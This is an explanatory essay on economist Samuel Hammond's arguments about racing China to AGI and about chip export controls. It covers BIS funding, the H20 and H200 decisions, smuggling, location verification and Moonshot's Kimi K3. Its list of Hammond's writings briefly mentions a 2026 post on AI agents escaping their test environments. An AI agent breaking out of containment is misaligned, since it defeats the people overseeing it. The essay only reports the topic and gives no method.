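# Samuel Hammond's "Second Best" on US-China AI competition, chips and export controls

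## Hammond, his newsletter and the US rules on chip sales to China

Samuel Hammond is a Canadian economist who works on artificial intelligence policy in the United States and writes a newsletter called Second Best. He argues that the US should reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) before China does, and that limits on selling advanced computer chips to China protect the American lead. He also thinks AGI is dangerous and wants the government to closely monitor the few companies trying to build it.

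Hammond is director of AI policy and chief economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning technology think tank called Lincoln Network until 2023. He previously directed social policy at the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank where he is still a senior fellow, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Samuel Hammond* page. He has also worked for the Canadian government on regional economic development and held a graduate fellowship at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute at George Mason University. He started writing about AI while he was Niskanen's social policy director. The host of From the New World's podcast interview *Samuel Hammond* introduced him by that title and linked to "Before the Flood", an essay on the future of AI that he wrote shortly after ChatGPT came out in 2022.

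Hammond came to semiconductors from welfare programmes and public administration, and his testimony to Congress reflects that background. Much of what he has said there about chips concerns state capacity, meaning whether a government agency has the people, money and tools to do what the law asks of it. In *BIS and the U.S.-China Competition*, Hammond (2024) told senators that the agency policing chip exports had only recently gone from one in-house Mandarin speaker to two, and that its agents worked with "what amounts to Google searches and giant spreadsheets". Similarly, in *Developing a National AI Strategy*, Hammond (2023) wanted every part of the machinery of government to be open to reform before AGI arrives, including social insurance and administrative law.

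Hammond is on the political right, though not all his views fit the usual pattern. In *The EA case for Trump 2024*, he described himself as a kind of rationalist who agrees with effective altruists (people who use evidence and calculation to work out how to do the most good) on several policy questions but disagrees with their utilitarian philosophy. He favoured a larger child tax credit. He also disclosed that he had taken part in the AI policy committee of Project 2025, the conservative plan for a second Trump term.

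### The newsletter and his other texts

Second Best is a free newsletter on Substack. Its name echoes the economic theory of the second best, which holds that if one part of an economy cannot meet the textbook conditions, forcing the other parts to meet them may make things worse. Hammond's motto is "The world is second best, at best." Reletter, a newsletter directory, counts 58 issues over about four years. It lists the newsletter as a weekly, but issues come out less often than that, and the latest five reach back a year or more. Those five are essays on whether language models really reason, a trip to the United Arab Emirates, the quarrel between "empiricists" and "extrapolators" about AI, machine consciousness, and AI systems that escape their test environments.

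Hammond's newsletter doesn't offer a running commentary on Nvidia, DeepSeek or export licences. Of those five issues, only the Emirates post comes near the subject. In *Notes from the UAE* (2025), which the Foundation for American Innovation reprinted in part, Hammond called himself "a proponent of chip export controls on China" and guessed that this was why his hosts had invited him. The Emirates trade heavily with China and are the planned site of a five-gigawatt AI campus full of American chips. He makes his case on chips mostly in short filings to the government, which contain specific requests. His longer essays are about AGI and institutions.

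His main texts, in order of date:

- 14 April 2023: *Funding the Bureau of Industry and Security* (2023), written testimony asking a House subcommittee to fund the export control agency in full.
- 8 July 2023: *Developing a National AI Strategy*, a comment to the White House science office that makes reaching AGI first, and deploying it safely, the main goal of US strategy.
- 23 August to 11 September 2023: *AI and Leviathan* (2023), a three-part essay whose working assumption is that powerful AI in everyone's hands will destabilise states at least as much as the printing press did.
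- 2024: "Ninety-five theses on AI", a Second Best post of short numbered claims, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz went through one at a time in *I Got 95 Theses But a Glitch Ain’t One*.
- 12 and 23 May 2024: *Supporting the Bureau of Industry and Security* (2024) and *BIS and the U.S.-China Competition*, nearly identical testimony to a House and a Senate subcommittee.
- 2024, before the November election: *The EA case for Trump 2024*, an essay that ends on the need for the US to get to AGI ahead of China.
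- 1 November 2024: The Cognitive Revolution's *The Case for Trump and the Future of AI* (2024), a podcast interview whose host disagreed with him about Trump, partly over relations with China.
- 2025: Center for Humane Technology's *The Narrow Path*, an interview about steering between centralised control and chaos.
- 19 December 2025: *Notes from the UAE*, the Second Best travel report.
- 12 August 2026: *The Sorcerer’s Apprentice* (2026), a Second Best post on AI agents breaking out of their test environments.
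- 27 August 2026: *Strengthening the U.S. Export Control Regime* (2026), a coalition letter to the leaders of the House of Representatives.

Even the "Ninety-five theses", his broadest statement on AI, contains little about China. The section headings that Mowshowitz quotes cover regulation, open-source models, superintelligence and the fate of institutions, but not China or chips.

Hammond signed the August 2026 letter on chips with Chris Griswold of American Compass and Steve Chartan of Heritage Action, so it reflects what three conservative organisations could agree on, rather than his views alone. The Foundation for American Innovation, where he works, published its fullest argument about chips, *DeepSeek’s Success Reinforces the Case for Export Controls* (2025), without an author's name, so it is evidence only of the Foundation's view.

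### AGI, compute, training, inference and export controls

AGI means, roughly, AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. There is no agreed stricter definition, and forecasts vary with the definition used. In his 2023 comment, Hammond cited the AI researcher Jeff Clune, who estimated a 30% chance that by 2030 a system would be able to do more than half of economically valuable human work. He also cited the forecasting site Metaculus, where the median date was 2032 for a test that required, among other things, a robot able to assemble a scale-model Ferrari. The looser definition, which doesn't require robotics, is enough for an argument about which country reaches AGI first.

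Compute is the processing power that AI models need, and specialised chips in data centres supply most of it. Engineers count it in floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are single arithmetic steps such as additions or multiplications. According to Hammond's comment, the largest model of 2022, Google's PaLM, took 2.5 × 10^24 FLOPs to build, and OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 10^25.

Most of those operations go into training, in which a program processes huge amounts of data and repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve its predictions. Training a leading model uses thousands of linked chips for weeks or months. Hammond put the cost at about $4.6 million for GPT-3 and over $100 million for GPT-4.

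Inference means running a trained model to get answers or work from it. A single answer takes little computing power, but serving hundreds of millions of users takes many chips, and so does running a model that reasons at length before it replies. A chip can be mediocre for training and still be good for inference, which is a large part of why officials have found it hard to say which chips are harmless.

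In everyday use, an export control is a rule that forbids the sale of listed goods abroad or requires a government licence for it. Cremean (2026) explains that American export controls can also restrict the movement of services, technology, information and money across borders. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls on chips. It sets a performance threshold, and a company must apply for a licence to sell China anything above it. Most of the disputes since 2022 have been about where to set the threshold and who gets a licence.

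### The chip rules from 2022 to January 2026

On 7 October 2022 the Biden administration restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Nvidia, the American company that dominates the AI chip market, could no longer sell China its H100, but it soon had a substitute, the H800, which was slightly less capable and legal to export. The government took a year to respond. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies complained to a House panel that officials had failed to foresee the H800 and that Chinese companies bought large numbers of them in the meantime, according to Export Compliance Daily's *US Should Make Better Use of Chip Export Control Authorities* (2025). DeepSeek, the Chinese laboratory whose R1 model startled American investors in January 2025, had H800s among its chips.

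BIS tightened the rule in October 2023 so that it covered the H800. The new limit was roughly the level of the H100, and the Foundation for American Innovation says the controls took full effect then, rather than in 2022. Nvidia again designed a chip, the H20, to fit under the limit. It was much weaker than the H100 at raw calculation but had fast memory, which made it useful for inference.

In December 2024 BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need beside their processors. According to Allen, BIS had signalled the move in July, which gave the Chinese company Huawei time to stockpile several years' supply. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the Diffusion Rule, a licensing scheme for AI chips that covered most of the world. The Trump administration dropped it that May.

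In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, which stopped the trade. In July it said it would grant the licences. *Scrapping AI Export Controls Is Self-Defeating*, a 2025 opinion piece in The Wall Street Journal, attributed the reversal to lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. It also argued that the H20 restriction had been working, though a few months is a short time in which to judge that.

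In December 2025, Trump made a larger concession, announcing that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 is far stronger than the H20, which the administration had considered too good to ship freely in April, and it exceeds the limit BIS set in 2023. BIS revised its rules to match in January 2026. According to *The Economics of Compute Export Controls*, BIS would review licences for chips up to about the H200's level case by case, and total sales to China could not exceed half the equivalent volume sold in the United States. The White House also proposed a 25% surcharge. The Council on Foreign Relations called the policy "strategically incoherent and unenforceable".

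Blackwell, the generation of Nvidia chips after the H200, stayed off the list. In *AI American Dream*, his June 2026 Senate testimony, Feith acknowledged that keeping Blackwell out of China was still the administration's headline policy, but he complained that the rest of the policy and its enforcement had drifted.

### Remote access and the defence bill

These rules did little to stop Chinese companies from renting controlled chips over the internet in data centres outside China. Since 19 November 2026, a BIS rule has required licences for advanced AI chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (November 2026), in "BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...". Hammond's 2023 comment advised against cutting Chinese firms off from American cloud providers, because training on US servers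 at least kept them under US jurisdiction. By May 2024, he was asking Congress to have the "remote-access" loophole measured.

Congress, meanwhile, was trying to take some of the decision out of the president's hands. Three bills cleared the House Foreign Affairs Committee in the first months of 2026, and the coalition letter that the Foundation for American Innovation published gives the votes:

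| Bill | What it would do | Committee vote |
|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Write the limits on the most advanced chips into law and attach conditions to sales of other advanced chips | 42–2, 21 January |
| Chip Security Act | Require technology that verifies where an advanced AI chip is, to make smuggling harder | 42–0, 26 March |
| MATCH Act | Bring allied controls on chipmaking equipment into line with American ones | 36–8, 22 April |

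Because margins like these don't get a bill to the floor, lawmakers usually try to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. By mid-July they were trying to do that with all three, and Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reported the Chinese government's protest. At the end of August, Hammond and his co-signatories wrote to Speaker Mike Johnson and Majority Leader Steve Scalise because they wanted the final bill to include the measures, which were reportedly in the Senate's version. By mid-October the full House had passed its defence bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another, according to Cooper and Burke (2026) in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*. The two chambers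 still had to agree on a single text.

Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, which oversees export controls, was the last holdout in Congress. He gave his approval on 3 December, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), which draws on Bloomberg. If enacted, the OVERWATCH Act would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the White House could not later reverse the ban by regulation alone. As of 5 December 2026 it was not yet law. Congressional leaders expected to release the combined text within days, but both chambers still had to vote on it, and the president, whose discretion it would limit, still had to sign it.

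## Why he thinks the United States should reach AGI first

Hammond's argument for being first takes up only a few lines near the end of *The EA case for Trump 2024*. Most of the essay is about drug prices, housing, tax and immigration. He turns to AI last, although he thinks it could matter more than everything else in the essay. In steps, the argument runs:

1. There is a real chance that AGI will arrive during the next presidential term, which ends in January 2029.
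2. The first country to build it has at least a modest chance of a decisive advantage, meaning a technological lead large enough to prevail over its rivals economically or militarily.
3. It would be better for the United States to hold that advantage than for China to hold it.
4. So the United States should get there first.

The argument works even if AGI probably won't arrive that soon and probably won't be decisive when it does. Hammond gives no figures, but suppose there is a 20% chance of AGI within the term and, if it arrives, a 10% chance that the first country to have it gains a decisive advantage. That gives a 2% chance that those four years determine which country dominates the world for a very long time, which is a large enough risk to worry about.

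That does not show that it is "surely imperative" for America to be first, as Hammond claims. A policy's value depends on how much it changes the outcome. If the US already has a 90% chance of beating China, and a crash programme would raise it to 95%, the programme changes the result in one twentieth of that 2%, or one case in a thousand. With stakes this high, that might still be worth a lot. But it has to be weighed against the programme's expense and harms, including any added chance that the AGI itself goes wrong, and Hammond leaves these out of the essay.

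He also doesn't say what America would do after winning. In *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern asks everyone who wants to race what they would do after getting AGI a year or two before China. China would presumably keep working and catch up, unless America used its lead to stop China or to get permanently out of reach.

Hammond came closer to an answer that autumn in *AI Under Trump?*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. He told the host, Nathan Labenz, that he expected a huge productivity boom as machines took over much of the work in research, factories and services, not a superintelligence that imposes American rule on the world. In his view, the country that had the boom first could spend the proceeds on defending itself. He thought China had probably already planted malicious code in American infrastructure, so he saw the US as racing to become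 able to credibly deter an attack.

Labenz asked why China shouldn't have a productivity boom too, if that was the prize. Hammond replied that dominance in chips and cloud computing would let America set the standards for how everyone uses AI. Elsewhere in the same conversation, he spoke of a decisive advantage "in perpetuity". Setting standards is a more believable goal than world domination, but it is a much smaller prize and justifies much less.

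### Why he expected more of Trump

Hammond drew on *Asymmetric Politics*, by the political scientists Matt Grossmann and David Hopkins, to argue that people who want the United States to reach AGI first should vote for Trump. Grossmann and Hopkins describe the Democratic Party as a coalition of social groups and the Republican Party as the vehicle of an ideological movement. Hammond reasoned that the dangers of AGI are still mostly theoretical, so interest groups have little reason to lobby about them, and a party driven by ideas is more likely to act. His example was Operation Warp Speed, the first Trump administration's vaccine programme, which no lobby had asked for. According to Hammond, it grew out of the convictions of free-market economists in the government, who had published a report on speeding up vaccines in September 2019, before the pandemic. He expected Democrats to let groups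 such as the teachers' unions block the reforms that AI would require.

In the interview, Hammond also argued that anyone who expects things to go badly by default should want a president who might do something unexpected, because only a gamble can change that course. Labenz accepted the logic but didn't think the default was that bad. He worried more about a crisis in which one person's decision could be catastrophic, and he thought Trump was much more likely to make such a crisis worse than better.

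Hammond's evidence about Trump's plans was thin. He cited a draft executive order with a section headed "Make America First in AI". According to The Washington Post's *Trump Allies Draft AI Order to Launch ‘Manhattan Projects’ for Defense* (2024), the order would have launched a series of large military technology projects, ordered a review of "burdensome" regulations and created industry-led bodies to evaluate AI models. Staff of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank run by former Trump officials, had worked on the draft, but the institute denied that it was an official position. Hammond also said, without giving readers a way to check, that members of the Project 2025 committee he served on had written memos on when AGI might arrive and its risks.

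Hammond told Labenz that Trump would probably repeal President Biden's executive order on AI but keep its provisions for monitoring the largest models. Trump repealed the order on his first day. The replacement he signed that week was mainly about keeping AI free of "ideological bias", according to *Three Months In, Evaluating Three Rationalist Cases for Trump*, a review posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in spring 2025.

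The reviewer thought Hammond's arguments "weren't very specific" but said he had got the focus on China he wanted. The reviewer also criticized Hammond and two other writers for paying too much attention to the Republican Party's history and too little to Trump himself. This seems right, and it bears on Hammond's central argument, since a theory about parties can't explain much about an unusually personal presidency. Hammond said at the time that it was "too soon to tell", though he conceded that "we’ve been mostly sampling from the left tail", meaning the bad end of the range of outcomes. Someone who recommends a gamble can always say that about a bad result. The credit for the China focus also looks generous now, because eight months later Trump agreed to sell China the H200.

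The Trump administration's later record on AGI is mixed at best. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called imminent AGI "a distraction", according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. A draft order that leaked in late 2025, published as *Here's the draft Trump executive order on AI*, dismissed the suspicion that AI might pose catastrophic risk as "purely speculative", though Trump later signed a different text. The closest thing to the promised Manhattan Projects was the Genesis Mission, which pools federal computers and data for scientific research. Officials compared it to the Apollo programme but announced no new money, the Daily Herald reported.

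In May 2026 Trump called off the signing of an order that would have let companies voluntarily show the government new models up to 90 days before release, according to Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*. He signed an order on evaluation and early access in June, but Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* describes that scheme as voluntary too. The administration did eventually pay some attention to frontier models, but it didn't show the ideological seriousness about AGI that Hammond had promised.

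### America builds models, China builds everything else

By 2026 Hammond was describing the race differently. He and Farrell Gregory compared the United States and China in *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition*, an essay in the summer issue of American Affairs. Hammond also posted a thread on the subject in May.

Hammond and Gregory first contrast the two countries' policies on software and hardware. The American government mostly leaves AI models alone but makes it hard to build the power stations, transmission lines and data centres they need. China does nearly the opposite. It regulates algorithms closely, while its cities hand out vouchers that typically cover 30 to 60% of the cost of renting computing power to train a model. An American data centre can wait up to a decade for permits, environmental review and a grid connection. In Guizhou, a poor and mountainous province,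 the local power company built five substations and 130 dedicated transmission lines for one cluster of data centres. But fast building hasn't made up for China's shortage of chips. They estimate that Guizhou's AI computing capacity is about a quarter of what Elon Musk's company xAI has at a single site in Memphis.

The two countries also have different goals. Leading American companies are trying to reach AGI by scaling up language models. Some Chinese companies are doing the same, and the heads of Moonshot and Zhipu have said that AGI is their mission. But many Chinese researchers think a machine has to act in the physical world to become generally intelligent, so they favour "embodied AI", such as robots and self-driving cars. Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer (2025), in *Embodied AI*, conclude that Beijing expects true dominance in AI to come from such machines.

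Hammond and Gregory think China's central government hasn't settled on one approach to AI. They think the most influential Chinese view treats AI like electricity, as something to use everywhere. The government's AI Plus plan of August 2025 aims for 70% "deep integration" of AI in six key areas by 2027, and Transformer points out that the plan doesn't mention AGI. The city of Hangzhou, where DeepSeek is based, pays a company 1 million yuan for making a model open source and five times as much for a product used in manufacturing or heavy industry.

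This partly undermines the picture of a race to one finish line. Hammond's argument doesn't require China to be sprinting towards AGI, only that China could get there first. But as Gwern remarks, it is easy to win a race when only one side is racing. The less China tries, the more likely America is to be first anyway, and the less an extra push would help.

China does care about AGI. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from a Washington security think tank, finds that AGI is moving up Beijing's list of priorities, though it isn't the guiding goal that it is in Silicon Valley and may never be. ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* describes a Chinese route to AGI through embodied machines. A robotics programme that looks in Washington like a modest plan to modernise factories could therefore turn out to be another route to AGI.

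Hammond and Gregory still think AGI will be a turning point in human civilisation. They call the American view of it "not so much wrong as incomplete", because a superintelligence that sits idle in a data centre makes nobody richer. The hardest step, they write, is getting from clever software to physical production, and China's advantage there could eventually offset America's lead in models. This is a substantial change from the 2024 essay, because a lead that China could offset even after America has AGI would not be decisive.

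### Is it enough to be first?

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, studied three industrial revolutions and concluded that national power depends less on who invents a technology than on who spreads it through the economy. According to UBS's introduction to his work, for example, Britain led in steam power, but the United States and Germany later overtook it.

Alvin Graylin, who spent 35 years helping American companies build technology businesses in China, applies a similar argument to AI in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*. He says AI progress is continuous, with no finish line, and rivals can copy it. America's nuclear monopoly lasted only four years. He puts the gap between the best American and Chinese models in spring 2026 at two or three months, down from 12 to 14 months, and notes that four of the six most-used models on OpenRouter, a service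 through which developers rent models, were Chinese. The OpenRouter figure is good evidence of adoption but weak evidence about who will build AGI, since cheap models can be popular without being the most capable.

The importance of reaching AGI first depends on whether a short lead would stay short. An AGI could do AI research, whereas steam engines couldn't design better steam engines, so the leading country might pull away. AI Frontiers' *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* accepts that a self-improving system could be the kind of breakthrough that lasting dominance would require, but considers it unlikely. ChinaTalk calls it a reasonable prediction that automated research will soon widen the American lead rapidly, but adds that China has its own ideas about self-improvement. Industrial history is a poor guide if that prediction is right, but Ding's argument looks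 very strong if it's wrong.

The productivity boom Hammond expects is a partial reply to Ding, because an AGI that can do engineering and office work could help spread its own use. But it can't get a transmission line approved, as Hammond partly concedes. As early as 2024, he told Labenz that energy would be the main bottleneck in the medium term, and he praised China's construction of power plants.

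CNAS takes a middle position, arguing that a country with AGI would still have to turn it into wealth, military strength or influence, and might fail. Yet it also recommends preparing to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first. People who doubt that AGI brings automatic dominance can still be very unwilling to come second. These objections refute the idea that being first would be enough, but not Hammond's "modest chance". Another few months' lead in models may therefore be worth less than building power stations or getting AI into factories.

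### Would American control be better?

In the essay, Hammond treats it as obvious that America should hold the advantage. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argues the point more fully in its scenarios for 2028, saying that democracies must lead because political systems can shape the rules and norms that govern AI. Anthropic has a commercial interest in American leadership, but that doesn't make its argument wrong.

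Labenz challenged Hammond on this, asking whether anyone who talks about Chinese values could say what they are. He also thought that if an AI were powerful enough to impose socialism on America, the question would be whether humanity survived it, whatever its makers' values, and that such an AI would almost certainly come from an American company. Hammond answered that Chinese law requires AI systems to reflect socialist values, and he thought people should take that seriously. He wanted enough separation for an open society to survive if AI took off in a country with very different values, but he didn't want to force American values on China.

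That answers the question about values, but particular people would hold the advantage, perhaps a president and some officials or the executives of one company, rather than America as a whole. Elections and courts restrain such people partly because rulers need the cooperation of soldiers, civil servants and taxpayers, and AGI could make them need it much less. A decisive advantage might therefore damage the institutions that make American control preferable.

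Hammond sees the danger, and told Labenz that the National Security Agency could already use AI to filter everyone's data and that he didn't want OpenAI to become a sovereign power. He expected the government and the leading laboratories to end up in a joint venture, and thought any superintelligence must be developed within a democratic structure. His model for a digital state was Estonia, which put its public services online with privacy protections built in. He also hoped that a Trump administration would be full of people who hated surveillance, some of whom might even pardon Edward Snowden, the contractor who exposed the agency's mass data collection.

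So his preference for American control depends on conditions the essay doesn't mention. It is still reasonable, because China is a one-party state in which no election can remove the leadership, and American institutions only have to hold up somewhat better than that for American control to be preferable. But China should be compared with America as it would be once a few people controlled AGI. The worse that America looks, the less risk it is worth taking to reach AGI before China.

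## Computing power as a strategic resource and the case for export controls

Hammond's plan for staying ahead of China depends on computing power. Researchers, data and money also matter, but researchers can move abroad and anyone can read a published method. Chips have to be manufactured and shipped, so a government can count them and stop them at a border.

In an April 2025 interview on the technology talk show TBPN, Hammond called hardware America's only structural advantage in AI, according to an automated summary, TBPN Digest's *Foundation for American Innovation economist Samuel Hammond* (2025). Feith, a former State Department official, similarly told senators that compute would probably decide the competition. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* proposes compute as the main unit for measuring how the two countries are doing. The paper also warns analysts against measuring whatever is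 easy to count, and chips are much easier to count than a laboratory's skill in using them.

### From chipmaking machines to electricity

The United States and its allies have the most control over the machines that make chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on silicon, and the Dutch government has never let it sell one to China. Controls are weaker on ASML's older immersion machines. Ball (2025), a colleague of Hammond's, told a House panel that these can print both ordinary chips and chips advanced enough to fall under US controls. The Dutch government lets certain Chinese firms buy some models for ordinary production, but Ball said the machines then go into storage or onto more advanced production lines.

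Nvidia and other American companies design the best chips, TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan, and South Korean companies supply most of the fast memory. The United States can block chip sales too, but it needs a lot of foreign cooperation.

China is stronger at the next step, building and powering data centres. According to TBPN Digest, Hammond told TBPN that China had added 446 gigawatts of generating capacity in a year while the United States had added none on net. The American figure is too low, since US developers added tens of gigawatts in 2024, far more than they retired, though much of it was solar panels and batteries. China still added far more, and most of its new capacity was also solar and wind. Hammond suggested spending $600 billion of tariff revenue on 200 small nuclear reactors of a standard design.

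*Chip production policy won't matter as much as you'd think*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that cheap power will pull data centres to China whatever America does about chips, because a chip that is 25% as efficient is still worth running, at least for inference, if electricity costs less than 25% as much. That would be right if electricity were the main cost, but the chip itself costs far more. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, a $30,000 chip that lasts four years and draws 1.3 kilowatts including cooling uses about $3,600 of electricity over its life. Even free power would save a Chinese company only about a tenth of the combined cost, which can't make up for much worse chips. Getting a grid connection at all is a bigger problem than the price of electricity, and mainly an American one.

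Training and inference are the last steps in the chain. Once chips are running in a Chinese data centre, the United States cannot control what anyone trains or runs on them, so export controls have to apply at an earlier step.

### Why a fixed limit gets tighter and harder to police

BIS based its limit on the performance density (processing power for a given area of silicon) of the best chips of 2022 and 2023. In his 2024 testimony, Hammond argued that such a limit becomes more restrictive every year even if it isn't changed. If the best chip is exactly at the limit today and the best chips double in performance every two years, the best chip China can legally buy will have half the performance of the world's best after two years and an eighth after six.

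But the number of chips above the limit grows too, and BIS has to track all of them. Hammond pointed out that forecasters expected Nvidia to triple H100 production in 2024 alone. An agency that stops the same share of smuggling every year therefore lets more and more chips through. If smugglers get 1% of 500,000 controlled chips, they have 5,000, but 1% of 5 million is 50,000, which is plenty for a leading laboratory.

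Hammond urged Congress to fund the full $223.4 million that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had requested for 2025, an increase of $43.11 million, or about 24%. He noted that the request was less than 1% of the $50 billion Congress had given the Commerce Department to support American chipmaking. Export licence applications had doubled in ten years to 40,000 a year. He wanted BIS to replace its spreadsheets with modern data systems and use machine learning to spot odd patterns in supply chains.

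His argument about the limit is sound, but it assumes that the government will leave the limit unchanged. BIS undid several years of tightening in one step when it made H200 sales possible in January 2026. The argument also assumes that China can't make good chips itself. If Chinese factories can mass-produce chips above the American limit, the limit no longer determines what China has. House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), a letter to the Commerce Department, makes the related point that officials should compare a chip with what China can get at scale at home, rather than with the best chip in America.

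### How the H20 got under the limit

The H20 shows how hard it is to write a good limit, because its memory is almost as fast as the H200's. The first two columns below give Nvidia's specifications. The third gives the most text each chip could produce for a single user when running a model with 70 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), each stored in one byte.

| Chip | 8-bit operations per second (trillions) | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | Ceiling for one user (tokens per second) |
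|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 296 | 4.0 | 57 |
| H100 | 1,979 | 3.35 | 48 |
| H200 | 1,979 | 4.8 | 69 |

A language model writes one token, or fragment of a word, at a time. For each token, the chip has to read the whole model from memory, which here means 70 gigabytes. The H20 reads 4,000 gigabytes per second, so it can write about 57 tokens per second. Each token also takes roughly two operations per parameter, or 140 billion in total, which the H20 could do more than 2,000 times a second. Its processors therefore spend most of their time waiting for memory, and making them faster would hardly help.

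Hammond signed a July 2025 letter from Carson, Cass and colleagues to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick opposing H20 sales. The signatories wrote that for inference "the H20 outperforms even the H100", according to California Insider. The table supports this for one user, but a company with many users can read the model once and produce a token for each of them. On the same simple assumptions, the H20 runs out of processing power at about 37 simultaneous users and the H200 at about 206. So the H100 should beat the H20 in a busy service with short conversations. Long conversations and long chains of reasoning help the H20, because each user takes up more memory and the chip can serve fewer at once.

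Training processes huge batches of text together, so it depends much more on calculation. It would take nearly seven H20s to match one H200. The H20 is therefore a poor chip for training, but a rich company can make up for this by buying many of them. Tencent has used H20s to train large models, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP.

Training and inference have also become harder to separate. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a problem, which is inference, and then learns from the good ones. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), an advocacy group, gave this as a reason to block about $16 billion of Chinese orders for H20s. In the TBPN interview that month, Hammond also said the chips must not go to China, and he complained that tariffs were distracting the Commerce Department from stopping the sales.

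### The leaks and his remedies

Nvidia no longer denies that smugglers are getting its chips into China. Jensen Huang admitted it under questioning at the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that hundreds of thousands of chips have been smuggled (Stan, 2026, *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*).

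According to financing documents seen by Bloomberg and described in Stan's article, Moonshot, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, agreed in August to rent 32 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips in the western Chinese city of Qingyang. The servers' owner, which describes itself as a drone distributor, bought them from a firm that mainly sells alcoholic drinks. The documents don't show where that firm got them. Moonshot disputes the documents and says it has no business relationship with the owner.

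The rent was $64.8 million, more than the budget increase Hammond had wanted for BIS. Bloomberg estimated it was about 350% above the American rate. If that is typical, the controls work something like a very heavy tax. Chinese companies can still get the chips, but far fewer of them for their money.

In 2024 Hammond asked Congress to have the Commerce Department assess "on-chip mechanisms", features built into a chip that help show where it is or who is using it. The Chip Security Act would go further and require some means of checking whether exported AI chips have been diverted. One way is to send a chip a message and time the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres away. A reply that fast to a server in Malaysia would show that the chip isn't in Beijing, provided nobody has tampered with the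 chip.

Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, criticises the version that the House committee passed in March. It would let the Commerce Department choose "periodic" inspections instead of location checks, and an owner who knows when the inspectors are coming can move the chips beforehand. It would also allow up to a year before the first requirement took effect. Rehman disclaims legal expertise, but both problems are plain from the text. In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), the Nvidia chief told senators that "no company alone can stop smuggling" and advertised Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia's tracking software.

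Location checks can't stop a Chinese company from remotely using a chip that is in a permitted location. The November 2026 rule against this remote-access loophole had an effect within the week, when Moonshot dropped a plan to use Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. The AI OVERWATCH Act would also cover remote access.

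That bill is also meant to cover legal sales. According to the August 2026 letter on the Foundation for American Innovation's site, it would allow sales of chips below the top tier only if they didn't help an adversary's military or leave American buyers short. Faisal reports that Congress would have 30 days to block a licence. The condition about military use is better than a fixed numerical limit, which Nvidia could design a chip to fit under. But the officials who approved the H200 would still have to judge each sale.

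The MATCH Act addresses the gap in equipment controls. It would give allies 150 days to align their rules and restrict sales by ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron. Negotiators have already weakened the bill by replacing a ban on servicing restricted machines in China with a requirement that companies get American permission. This matters because China already has many of these machines, and they need regular maintenance. ASML still expects about 20% of this year's revenue to come from China, so the Dutch government has a strong reason to resist.

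All three bills had wide support in committee, but in early December 2026 they were still waiting for the final votes on the defence bill.

### Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026. According to The Next Web, it has 2.8 trillion parameters and matched Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on several measures. Within a week, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, said Moonshot had acquired servers with GB300 chips, from the banned Blackwell line, and had used more of them in Thailand. He said it had "likely" trained its models on them, according to ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026).

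Other reporting broadly supports this account. The Information's *Chinese AI Startup Moonshot Seeks More Nvidia Blackwell Chips for Next Model* also says that Moonshot trained K3 on Nvidia chips, and that its larger successor would need more of them. Ferreira (2026), in *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*, adds that Moonshot got around China's import rules as well as America's export rules. Alibaba reportedly supplied about 20,000 Nvidia chips, but denied that they were H200s and wouldn't say what they were.

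K3 proves that the controls have gaps, as the August letter argues. A critic could just as well cite it as proof that the controls failed, since a Chinese company got close to the American frontier anyway. But Moonshot apparently went to great trouble and expense to get American chips when it could have bought Chinese ones, and it still wants more, which is good evidence for Hammond's claim that compute is China's weak point. The episode does little to show that the controls, as BIS enforced them up to the summer of 2026, could keep a determined company away from the frontier.

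Kratsios also accused Moonshot of distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a better one, in this case Anthropic's Fable. If he is right, part of K3's ability came from American compute that Moonshot did not have to buy. Chip controls do not prevent distillation, which reduces the advantage of having more compute.

### Do the controls help China in the long run?

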